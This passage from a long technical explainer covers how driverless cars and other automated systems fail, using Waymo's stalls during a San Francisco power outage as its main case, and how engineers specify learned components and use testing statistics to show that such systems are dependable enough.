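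Waymo told the state regulator that its cars in the affected area had stopped 1,593 times for at least two minutes, unable to proceed without outside help. Some news reports mistook this for the number of cars operating there, which was 829. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. After the rest, staff had to retrieve it manually.

Remote assistance works on an ordinary day because few cars need help at once. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had 70 remote assistants for about 3,000 cars nationwide, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). If all 70 were on duty and each request took one minute, they could handle 70 requests a minute. If 80 arrived every minute, the queue would grow by 10 a minute. After 20 minutes, 200 cars would be waiting, and the next car to ask would wait almost three minutes.

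The cars' shared design made such a surge likely, because the same unfamiliar conditions caused many of them to send requests for help at once. In a conventional taxi fleet, every car has its own driver, so the number of people who can deal with a dark traffic light grows with the fleet. Waymo had never had enough staff to handle so many simultaneous requests, so the shortage was not the result of losing drivers who once did this work.

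The city's emergency services then had trouble reaching the company. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, totaling 2 hours and 36 minutes. They spent most of that time on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another was in the way when firefighters arrived at the burning substation, and some of them had to move it instead of doing their assigned work.

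Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m., more than three and a half hours after the first fire crew reached the substation. Reports of problems with driverless cars peaked between 6 and 8 p.m. The city's transport agency counted 42 incidents that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It believes the true number was higher, because its staff put emergency work before paperwork.

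Stopping is often a safe way for a single car to fail, but hundreds of stops in the same part of a city can block emergency responders. Passengers also had fewer alternatives than usual because the power cut had reduced local rail services, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

### What Waymo changed

Waymo updated its software so it can tell the whole fleet about a regional outage. Its product director said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that cars then don't need to consult an assistant at dark traffic lights. This addresses the main cause of the backlog. It also removes a safety check the company had added, so the cars must now avoid any mistakes the assistants would have caught.

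Waymo told the hearing that it had trained its hotline staff further and now sorted problems by urgency, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). It declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity to respond. It also would not commit at the hearing to connecting its software to the city's alerts about areas to avoid. In May 2026, at the request of the state regulator's staff, Waymo submitted more information about protecting riders during disruptions (CPUC, 2026).

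The software update would help less in an emergency that caused different problems for the cars. An earthquake could block roads and disrupt communications, leaving cars unable to reach an assistant.

### Practising without the device

Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. A simple simulator can teach how a process behaves, but learning to react quickly and accurately requires a realistic one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has imagined, so she also recommended teaching operators general ways of solving problems.

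van de Sande and colleagues propose scheduled periods without AI for doctors. The colonoscopy studies do not show how much this would help. Doctors in both Poland and Japan continued to do about half their examinations without AI, yet detection fell in Poland and held up in Japan. If the Polish decline was real, frequent practice did not prevent it. Without that practice it might have been worse, but neither study compared different amounts.

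van de Sande and colleagues also recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately. This would reveal a decline that a combined figure could hide, but it takes a lot of data. Standard statistical methods need about 1,250 examinations in each of two periods to detect a fall from 30% to 25% reliably. The Polish doctors averaged about 42 each in the three months before AI, so one doctor would need more than seven years to complete a single period. A hospital could detect a decline across its whole staff much sooner than in any one doctor.

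### Reducing service in stages

A device can also give people more time to take over by reducing its service in steps. A taxi company could stop accepting new passengers once requests for remote help passed a set level, then send cars to parking places while the remote assistants could still keep up. Waymo brought its cars back in waves, but only after many had stopped in traffic. The timing suggests that starting earlier would have helped, though it's unclear from the outage how much.

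Bainbridge warned against automation whose performance declines gradually, because operators may not notice the failure until they can no longer control it. An automatic controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it. She wrote that automatic systems "should fail obviously". Designers can follow this advice and still reduce a system's functions in stages, by making each step clear to the people who may have to take over.

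The right fallback also depends on how much time is available. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap. An aircraft cannot shut down in flight, so pilots may need thoroughly practised responses that give them time to think. If a failure develops within seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable. She concluded that engineers should not build the process if they cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable.

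### Rehearsing the fallback

San Francisco has asked state regulators to require emergency plans from driverless-car companies, with stricter demands on larger fleets. It also wants companies to test these plans with city agencies in discussion exercises and, if an agency requests it, on the road. An exercise could expose a shortage of hotline staff before an emergency does. During an emergency on 8 June 2025, the city's dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to Waymo without getting an effective response.

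Written procedures cannot cover every situation. Bainbridge found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence that the system lacks. A useful exercise would therefore include events that the plan does not mention, such as a power cut that also disables the hotline.

Exercises also need a measurable standard. A California law required driverless-car companies, by 1 July 2026, to let emergency workers reach a human operator by phone within 30 seconds. Meeting that limit would prevent another 53-minute wait, but an operator who answers promptly may still be unable to move the car. Exercises should therefore also measure how long the company takes to clear the road when hundreds of its cars need help at once.

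## Specifying what a learned component must do

Engineers cannot properly test a device, prove anything about it or build a guard for it until somebody has stated what it must do. People usually write this specification before they write ordinary software, but they often never write one for a learned component. Adelard describes current AI applications as generally lacking a specification of expected behaviour, which makes their hazards very difficult to analyse.

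In his Communications of the ACM column, Parnas wanted researchers to replace questions about machine intelligence with more specific ones, such as whether a computer can "safely control the speed of a car when following another car". Engineers can specify one part of this task exactly but can hardly specify another part at all.

### From hazard to specification

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. For a car following another, the obvious hazard is a gap too short to stop in. Braking hard for no reason is also a hazard, because another driver may be close behind.

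A safety requirement is a condition that must hold in the world to keep people safe. "The car never has an accident" is too strong, because no car can guarantee it. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a car in the middle lane of a busy highway, which cannot stop the cars around it from swerving into it. A workable requirement is that the car never runs into the vehicle ahead, provided that vehicle does not reverse or brake harder than a stated limit. Designers must also require reasonable progress, or a car that kept half a mile from everyone would meet the requirements.

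A specification describes what the device must do for the requirement to hold. Here, the car must measure the gap and both speeds, calculate the shortest safe gap, and brake whenever the real gap is shorter. This is enough only if some things outside the software are true, for example that the brakes work and the tyres grip. On ice, the car could follow its specification and still crash because the tyres slip.

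### The minimum following distance

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, calculate the shortest safe gap in a model they call Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They assume that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the stated limit allows. The rear car speeds up until it responds, and then brakes less hard than the front car. The shortest gap that still prevents a collision is:

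d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b₁) − v_f²/(2b₂)

- d is the minimum distance between the front of the rear car and the back of the front car. If the formula gives a negative number, d is zero.
- vᵣ is the speed of the rear car, and v_f is the speed of the front car.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most the rear car may accelerate during that time.
- b₁ is the least the rear car will brake once it has responded.
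- b₂ is the most the front car will brake.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (67 miles an hour), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b₁ = 4 and b₂ = 8 metres per second squared. The rear car covers 15.25 metres and reaches 31 metres per second before it starts to brake. It then needs 120.1 metres to stop, while the front car needs 56.25. The minimum gap is therefore 15.25 + 120.1 − 56.25, or about 79 metres. The result depends heavily on the chosen values.

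| Change to the example | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| None | 79 m |
| Front car can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 90 m |
| Rear car takes 1.5 seconds to respond | 127 m |
| Rear car brakes at 8 m/s² instead of 4 | 19 m |
| Vehicle ahead is stationary | 135 m |

When the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car must start braking within its response time and keep braking until it has stopped or the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that does this will never hit the one in front, as long as the assumptions hold. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies RSS, including for cars driving towards each other.

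The front car's braking limit is an assumption, because the rear car cannot determine what brakes the front car has. A higher limit covers more cases but forces the rear car to keep further back. With no limit, the rear car would have to keep 135 metres away, as if every vehicle ahead were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help choose the values, since they determine what drivers may assume about each other.

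RSS also lets a driver assume that no stopped car is hidden just beyond the vehicle ahead. Without this assumption, the driver would again need enough room to stop completely, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider incompatible with normal highway driving. But the assumption can be wrong, as in the Philadelphia crash, where the car ahead of the Ford swerved around two stopped cars. Under RSS, the driver must brake or swerve as soon as the obstacle is visible, which may be too late.

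A specification like this can leave some choices to learned components. Parnas distrusted rules of thumb in software, but accepted them when they were used only to choose among several answers the specification allowed. Similarly, a learned component could choose the smoothest way to drive within the limits that RSS sets.

### Recognising the vehicle ahead

The RSS rule is exact only if the car measures the gap and the speeds correctly. It gives no protection from a vehicle the car has not detected. If the car measures the speed of the vehicle ahead as 30 metres per second when it is actually 20, it will keep a gap of 79 metres instead of the 110 it needs.

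Even the required accuracy of measurements is hard to specify. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car travelling at 30 metres per second with a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead. An error of 5 metres in the vehicle's position is only about 3% of the distance, but a sideways error of that size could make the vehicle appear to be on the roadside instead of in the lane. The car would then carry on when it should be braking at 3 metres per second squared. A specification that allowed errors of up to 5% of the distance would permit this mistake. They therefore propose measuring sideways position relative to the lane.

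"Recognise every vehicle" has no definition comparable to the distance formula. A dictionary or a traffic law can define a vehicle, but the software receives only the brightness values of an image. A full specification would have to identify which combinations of values show a vehicle, and nobody knows how to write one. Parnas describes an early version of the problem. Researchers asked people how they told an "8" from a "B". People could do this, but the rules they gave consistently failed when programmers tried them.

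*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) notes that developers use machine learning for perception tasks because they can't state clear requirements for them. The lack of clear requirements weakens guarantees about the whole car, which depend on assumptions about what it perceives. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) examines 104 papers offering guarantees for systems in which software controls physical equipment. Those papers often left their assumptions about sensing and perception vague, and rarely stated any about neural networks.

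### A numerical target for one component

Engineers can specify how often a component may fail even without a definition of what it recognises. They start from an acceptable rate of harm and divide it among the parts of the system.

For self-driving cars, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for at most one dangerous sensing mistake in a billion hours. They propose three sensing systems based on different technologies, with the car acting on the majority result. Let p be the chance per hour that one system misses a danger, and assume the same chance that it reports a false one. Let c be how many times as often two systems make the same mistake together as they would if their mistakes were independent. The chance per hour that the majority result is dangerously wrong is then at most 6cp².

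If the systems fail independently, c is 1, and each is allowed to make each kind of mistake about once in 77,000 hours. If they fail together 100 times as often as coincidence predicts, each has to make mistakes one-tenth as often. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect little overlap, because bad weather affects cameras but not radar, while irrelevant metal objects confuse radar but not cameras. But the Fords' cameras and radars both had trouble with stationary vehicles at night, so engineers would have to measure c rather than assume it is small.

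*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works from the safety of a whole system down to the performance of a single neural network. The example is an aircraft system that detects "No Entry" signs while the pilot taxis and warns the crew about them.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The aircraft enters a prohibited area |
| Acceptable failure rate for the warning | 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
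| Share given to the sign detector | 1 in 5,000 taxi operations |
| Rule for confirming a sign | The network detects it in at least 6 of 12 images |
| Target for the network | It misses the sign in at most 1 image in 10 |

The last step uses the binomial distribution to calculate how often the detector fails, which happens when the network misses the sign in at least 7 of the 12 images. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability 0.1, independently of the other images, the detector fails about once in 20,000 times, well within the limit. The miss rate could be as high as 0.124 and still meet the limit.

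The target looks easy to meet because the calculation assumes that misses in the 12 images are independent. But the images show the same sign within a short time, so if snow covers part of the sign, it does so in all 12. In the extreme case where the network misses either every image or none, a miss rate of 1 in 10 would make the detector fail 1 time in 10, which is 500 times the limit. The specification should therefore limit how often misses occur together, as well as the miss rate.

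The first number in the table depends on how pilots use the warning. The system's designers classed a missing warning as a minor failure because pilots look for the signs themselves and the warning is only a backup. If pilots come to rely on the warning and look less carefully, a missing warning becomes more serious and the target is too lenient.

Another method is to find the target by simulation. *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems* (2023) starts with a limit on how often an aircraft's collision-avoidance system may fail. It then uses a simulator of the complete system to find which combinations of perception-system characteristics, such as detection rate and field of view, keep failures within that limit. This method accounts for how the parts interact, but errors in the simulator can make the target wrong.

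Developers also borrow performance targets from guidance documents. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes SMIRK, a demonstration system that brakes for pedestrians in a simulator. Its developers required 93% accuracy for pedestrians within 80 metres, a figure they took from an example in one such document and checked in their own tests. They also limited missed detections to 7% within 50 metres, and required that in 99% of five-image sequences, the software miss a pedestrian in at most one image.

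These numbers do not fit together well. If the software missed 7% of images, each independently of the others, only about 96% of sequences would pass. To reach 99%, it could miss only about 3% of images. More importantly, the 93% describes what the component can do. It does not come from any stated limit on how often the car may hit someone, so somebody still has to show that it is safe enough.

### Labelled data as the specification

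A failure rate is meaningful only if people can tell which outputs are failures. Usually, people label a large set of images and count any output that disagrees with the labels as wrong, so the labelled images serve as the specification.

This works well for any image in the set, because a person can look at it and see whether it shows a car. But the set does not define what the component should do with other images. Developers can only assume that it will treat similar images similarly, with no definition of "similar."

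The labels can also be wrong, or correct under a definition that doesn't suit the user, as with the billing codes used as labels for Epic's first sepsis model. SMIRK's developers wrote requirements for the data too. For example, the box marking each pedestrian had to contain the whole person and be at most 10% larger than necessary in any dimension. Such rules make the labels consistent, but someone still has to decide what to label.

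### Human performance as the standard

Hu and colleagues propose that if a change to an image does not affect people's ability to recognise what it shows, it should not affect the software's ability either. Engineers can apply this standard without defining what a car is.

Researchers altered photographs in eight ways, such as adding frost, blur or noise. About 2,000 people saw images for a fifth of a second each and said whether each one showed a car. The researchers scored the visible damage to each image from 0 to 1 and found the level at which people's accuracy fell significantly. For frost in one set of photographs, this level was 0.84. They therefore required the software to be at least as accurate on images with up to that much frost as on the originals. A second requirement limits how often the software may change its answer when the image changes.

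None of the 13 image-recognition models tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, though some came close and none had been trained to meet them. Adding noise lowered the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used model, from 99.5% to 99.1%. Changing the contrast lowered the accuracy of another model, tested on smaller and blurrier pictures, from 99.4% to 91.3%.

The standard compares the software's performance on altered images with its performance on the originals, so software that performs poorly on both can pass. In an illustration by Hu and colleagues, a model that is right on one-third of the originals and one-third of the altered images meets the accuracy requirement. The software therefore needs a separate requirement for its accuracy on the originals.

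The limits also apply only to the kind of images people were shown. People's accuracy held until damage from image compression reached a level of 0.94 on one set of pictures, but only until 0.60 on the blurrier set. A carmaker would need new experiments for its own cameras and for harder tasks than deciding whether a picture shows a car.

Human performance is also a low standard in some conditions. If fog hides a stopped car from people, the software can meet the requirement without detecting it. That may be reasonable, but it is little help to a manufacturer that wants a car 100 times safer than a human driver.

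### Robustness to stated changes

Developers can usefully require the software to give the same answer when an image changes in a specified way, even without comparing it with humans. They often limit the changes to ones that people can barely see. They can then state the requirement in exact mathematical terms and try to prove that the software meets it.

But a component that misses a stopped car in the original image can still meet the requirement by missing it in every altered version. Models can also rank differently on accuracy loss and consistency. When Hu and colleagues tested seven models on compressed images, the model with the second-smallest drop in accuracy was the least consistent.

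Someone also has to choose which image changes to test. Hu and colleagues began with 50 from existing software libraries, checked them against a list of hazards for computer vision, and tested eight. These cover many of the ways weather or a camera can degrade an image, but none of them turns a photograph of an upright lorry into one of an overturned lorry, which a car may also meet on the road.

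### Minimum performance for each subgroup

Developers can require a minimum level of performance for each kind of input, so that good results on common cases cannot hide poor results on rare ones. SMIRK's developers required it to recognise pedestrians of any size or appearance, in any upright pose. They also wanted data that represented both sexes and different ages fairly.

The simulator offered eight suitable human figures. All the children were boys and all the road workers were men, so tests with these figures could not show how well SMIRK would detect a girl.

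More data would help, but the number of subgroups grows quickly. Ten types of vehicle in six kinds of weather, four kinds of light and five ranges of distance make 1,200 combinations, and each needs enough examples to measure. Developers have to merge some of them, and a merged group can hide a weakness just as the overall average can.

### A narrower operating domain

If developers cannot specify a task for all conditions, they can limit the conditions the system must handle. SMIRK's operational design domain is a single-lane country road with clear markings, in clear daylight with the sun overhead. The car may go no faster than 70 kilometres an hour, and there is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The developers chose this narrow domain so that they could make a full safety argument.

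In an older example from Parnas, a research laboratory tried to build a robot that could find tools in a box where assembly workers had thrown them, but no vision software could pick out the right tool from the heap. The engineers then had workers hand each tool to the robot, which put it in the box and recorded its position, so the robot no longer had to recognise anything. Parnas concluded that changing the problem is wiser than accepting a solution that only usually works.

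A road is harder to adapt to a device than a toolbox is. Limiting a device to a narrow range of conditions makes it less useful, and the device or its user must notice when conditions fall outside that range. SMIRK uses another learned component to reject images unlike its training data. Designers may also set the wrong limits, as Ford did with its hands-free mode.

### What the standards ask for

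Standards for learned components mostly specify which questions developers must answer and what evidence they must keep. Developers choose and justify the numerical requirements themselves.

In the car industry, an older standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards caused by hardware failures and software bugs. ISO 21448, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2022, covers hazards that arise because the design or the sensors are not good enough for the situation, even though nothing has broken. One example is Ford's cruise control ignoring a stationary car. ISO 21448 requires developers to identify the situations that could cause such hazards, test the system in them, improve it, and look for dangerous situations they had not thought of.

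ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for the AI component from those for the vehicle, specify and check the data, and build an argument that the result is safe enough. A PAS is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue sooner than a full standard.

AMLAS is a method from the University of York, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, offer as guidance without legal force. It has six stages:

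1. Define the scope, including the safety requirements that the component inherits from the system.
2. Turn these into requirements for the machine-learning model.
3. Specify and collect the data.
4. Train the model.
5. Verify it on data that the developers did not use for training.
6. Test it within the complete system.

Each stage adds evidence to an assurance case, a structured argument that the component is safe enough for a stated use. SMIRK's developers followed the method and produced all 34 of the documents and other items it calls for. These let an outsider trace each requirement back to a hazard and see where numbers came from, such as the 93% target, which came from an example in AMLAS itself.

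In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance asking developers to define a learned component's operating domain, justify the data, and estimate how well the model will perform on new inputs. In November 2025 it opened a consultation on more detailed proposals. SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write technical standards for aircraft, have a joint group working on a standard for learned components. In July 2025, Pai described the industry's guidelines as still in preparation.

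Pai also found that the available aviation guidance did not explain how to turn an acceptable failure rate for a system into a valid performance requirement for its learned component. Aviation has little experience with this step because its established guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities for software and rely on a rigorous development process to remove mistakes. Pai argues that a learned component needs a failure probability even if it always gives the same answer to the same image, because nobody can predict which images it will receive. The probability therefore holds only for a stated mix of conditions, which the specification must include.

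### Drafting specifications with foundation models

Some researchers hope that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots, can help people write specifications. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, suggest that these models could extract requirements from ordinary documents, translate them into a form a computer can check, and identify missing assumptions or contradictions.

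They also want a specification to cover the connections between components. For example, a perception component that reports a pedestrian should also report how uncertain the detection is, when and where the observation applies, and under what conditions the answer is likely to be reliable. If those conditions don't hold, it should report that the answer is unknown. In Parnas's example, such a specification would stop the car from treating "no vehicle detected" as proof of an empty lane.

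Zheng and colleagues present this as a research agenda. They insist that people treat the models as assistants and check the drafts independently. Software can check whether a draft is well formed and internally consistent. Engineers can also trace each statement to a requirement and compare the draft with how the system behaves.

These checks are better at finding errors in the draft than omissions from it. A model could write the RSS formula correctly but never mention that a stopped car might be hidden from view. If the same model also wrote the tests, it would probably leave that case out of them too.

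A foundation model used as a component of the device is even harder to specify. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers train these models for a general objective, such as predicting the next word, and discover what they can do afterwards. Evaluators often have no fixed set of right answers, so they may argue only that the system is no worse than what it replaces. An outside supplier may also change the model without notice, leaving the device's developers with evidence about a version no longer in use.

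## Measuring dependability by testing and by use

Once engineers have specified how rarely a device may fail, they can run it and count the failures. This may be enough for a modest target, but testing against the strictest targets would take thousands of years. Engineers therefore need other grounds for confidence as well, and these are hard to find for a learned component.

### What a run without failures shows

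Suppose a device fails at random, at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is:

P(no failure in t hours) = e^(−λt)

If the device fails once in 1,000 hours on average, it has a 37% chance of running for 1,000 hours without failing and a 5% chance of running for 3,000. An engineer who sees it run for 3,000 hours without failing can say, with 95% confidence, that it fails less than once in 1,000 hours on average. In general, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below λ per hour takes about 3/λ hours without a failure, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. For 99% confidence, it takes about 4.6/λ hours.

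"Confidence" here means only that a device worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. The probability that this particular device is within the limit also depends on what engineers knew about it beforehand.

| Target | Confidence | Operation needed without a failure |
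|---|---|---|
| 1 failure in 1,000 demands | 99% | About 4,600 demands |
| The US road death rate | 95% | About 275 million miles |
| 1 failure in a billion hours | 95% | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |

The first row is an example from *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011). Kalra and Paddock, of the RAND Corporation, calculated the second in 2016 from a rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover the distance in that row, according to Strigini (2021). For the third row, a thousand devices running continuously would need 340 years.

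One failure during the test raises the amount of testing needed for 95% confidence from 3/λ to about 4.7/λ, which is 435 million miles for road deaths. A device must be much better than its target to have a good chance of passing. One that only just meets the target has a 5% chance of completing the 3/λ test without a failure, and one that is ten times better has a 74% chance.

### Two shortcuts that fall short

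Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA looked for ways to shorten such tests and found none that worked for the strictest targets. They presented their argument in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991) and published a journal version in 1993.

One shortcut is to correct each fault as testing reveals it, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the curve. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli used, a program at first failed on 98% of its inputs. After five corrections, it failed on fewer than 1 in 1,000. They estimated that engineers would have to remove about 17 faults before the program, handling one input a minute, failed less than once in a billion hours. Finding the last of these faults would take about 22 billion inputs, or 42 years of testing at 1,000 times the normal speed. For five other programs, the estimates ranged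 from 19 to 66 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the faults that cause the most failures show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and correcting it improves the program less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A correction can also introduce a new fault, and engineers who rely on testing alone can rule that out only by running the program for a long time again.

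The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and to act on the majority result. Suppose each version runs once a second and fails once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, the majority is wrong about once in 100 million hours. If their failures are not independent, Butler and Finelli calculate that the system could fail as often as once in 100 hours. To show that two versions almost never fail together, engineers would have to measure a rate as low as the target for the whole system, which takes as much testing as measuring the whole system directly. The three sensing systems that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed for cars have the same problem.

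Littlewood and Strigini argued that nobody could demonstrate a rate as low as one failure in a billion hours for complex software before putting it into use. They did not think such targets were absurd, since that rate amounts to about a one-in-ten chance of a single failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, denied that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, as some readers had thought. They noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the software that scores the results is right. They also disagreed with readers who concluded that nobody should ask for the number because nobody can demonstrate it. Without probabilities, they argued, there is no good way to settle which development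 practices produce safer systems.

### Conditions that a test must meet

The arithmetic assumes that the test cases resemble real use and occur in the same proportions. For example, camera software that fails only in heavy rain at night could pass 4,600 tests in dry weather, but the result would provide no evidence about its performance in the rain.

Someone also has to judge each result correctly, which can be difficult for driving software. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that can overrule a car's planned movement. Engineers can see what happens when the monitor allows the movement, but if it brakes and nobody is hurt, they don't know whether braking was necessary. They have to simulate what the car would otherwise have done, and the simulation may be wrong.

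A log may count failures without separating false alarms from missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad show that engineers who use such a log can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be cautious.

Finally, the system has to stay the same. Strictly, every software update restarts the count, because an update can make the system less safe, as when a Waymo update led cars to pass stopped school buses. Engineers can carry over some evidence if they have good reason to think that a change made nothing worse, but old evidence has limited value. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which a vehicle moves to new operating conditions and completes 200 scenarios there without a failure. The assessor is then 84% confident that the vehicle meets its target. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old conditions raises this to only 90%,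 and adding more after that makes very little difference.

### Combining a test with earlier confidence

Bloomfield and Rushby point out that if engineers know only that a system has run for n hours without a failure, it has about an even chance of running for another n hours without one. By the same reasoning, its chance of running for another 10n hours without a failure is about 1 in 11. No airliner could enter service on that evidence alone. But aviation engineers have also examined the requirements, design and code in detail, and have good reason to think the software contains no dangerous faults.

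Conservative Bayesian inference is a way of combining that confidence with a test. Let P be the engineers' confidence before the test that the system has no faults of the kind that matter. If it does have such faults, let q be its chance of failing in any hour. After n hours without a failure, the chance of another m hours without one is:

R = [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(n+m)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^n]

Nobody knows q, so engineers use whichever value makes R lowest. Strigini and Povyakalo proved in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (2013) that no other assumption about the faulty case gives a lower result. The worst value is intermediate, because if q were high, the test would probably have revealed the fault, and if q were tiny, the fault would probably not cause a failure in the next m hours.

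Suppose the probability P that a system has no faults is 95%, and a system that passes a test of n hours must then run for m = 10n more. Out of 1,000 such systems, 950 have no faults and 50 do. In the worst case, about 39 of the faulty systems pass the test, but only 3 of those last the next 10n hours. So 989 systems pass the test, and 953 of them, about 96%, then run ten times as long without failing. For a system that engineers know nothing about, the chance is 1 in 11.

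Most of the 96% comes from the 95% that the engineers started with. The test still matters because it shows that frequent failures are unlikely. Strigini and Povyakalo give the example of aircraft software with a 10% chance of containing a dangerous fault. If that fault might bring down one flight in 100, few people would accept the risk without some evidence from operation.

The table shows how confident engineers must be beforehand that a system has no faults. The figures come from *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022).

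| Future operation, compared with failure-free operation so far | To be 90% sure of no failure | To be 95% sure | To be 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fifth as long | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| Equally long | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 times as long | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 10 times as long | 86% | 93% | 99% |

Modest confidence before a test helps engineers a lot if they want to predict only a little further ahead. To predict far ahead, they need almost as much confidence before the test as they want after it.

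### Extending use in stages

A new type of aircraft may fly for a billion hours in total, but very few of those hours come in its first year. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that engineers might need confidence in only the first 100,000 hours. If they are already 95% confident that the system has no faults, 10,000 hours of testing would be enough. If the first year passes without a failure, the 110,000 hours so far justify confidence in the next 1.1 million, and so on. Five such stages would reach 1.6 billion hours. The risks of the stages add up to no more than 5%, because the engineers started with 95% confidence that there were no faults.

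In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) argue that software certification in commercial aviation works this way, although certifiers do not describe it in these terms. They offer this as a theory to test, partly by asking certifiers whether they find it plausible.

A growing fleet uses up its permitted operation faster. Suppose past operation without a failure supports five times as much future operation. If the number of vehicles stays constant, one year without a failure supports five more years. If a company adds vehicles at a steady rate, the total distance driven grows with the square of time, and Bishop and colleagues show that one year then supports only √6 − 1, or about 1.45, more years. Five years would support another 7.2 years, but doubling production at that point would cut this to 5.8 years. A company can therefore keep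 its risk within a chosen limit by controlling how fast it adds vehicles.

Philip Koopman, a researcher in self-driving safety, objects to extending a system's use in stages when the only support is testing and accumulated experience. He accepts it when engineers already have justified confidence in the system. He also points out that the earliest users take more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that they do, but consider this ethical as long as the risk is already tolerable at the first stage and later experience only lowers the estimated risk. Their reply holds only if the earlier confidence was right. On public roads, pedestrians and other drivers also share the early risk without having been asked.

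This argument no longer holds after a single failure, because the failure shows that the system had a fault. In aviation, investigators look for the cause and regulators order a correction. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet considerably safer in the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect. Bishop and colleagues are less sure that this applies to machine learning, where attempted repairs might only make the failure rate go up and down.

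### Why earlier confidence is hard to earn for a learned component

Engineers can sometimes be confident that simple, carefully checked software has no dangerous faults, but they can hardly be as confident about a component that reads camera images, because they know it gets some images wrong. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) says that nobody can expect a self-driving car's software to be free of faults, because it relies on imperfect machine learning.

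Engineers can instead start from confidence that the failure rate is very low, but the gain is smaller. Bishop and colleagues report a calculation for road deaths in which an assessor is 90% sure, before any road test, that a car is 100 times safer than the human average. To become 95% sure that the car is at least as safe as the average, the assessor would still need 69 million miles without a death. This is a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's distance, but the assessor has to start with a belief much stronger than the conclusion.

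It is also unclear who could judge such a probability well. Strigini and Povyakalo note that people are good at this mainly when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters and horse-racing bookmakers do. An expert in safety-critical software sees few products and may never learn how often the best ones would fail. Even an expensive assessment can be badly wrong, and Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples.

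The prospects are better for a vehicle with a simple job in a controlled place, such as a self-moving crane in a factory. There, a simple emergency system that stops the vehicle when something is in the way might be enough to justify substantial confidence. On public roads, dangerous situations are too varied for such a system to recognise them all.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's driverless taxis provide the largest real-world test. Waymo's *Safety Impact* covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas through June 2026.

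| Crashes involving a Waymo car | Expected from human drivers | Actual | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Someone reported injured | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

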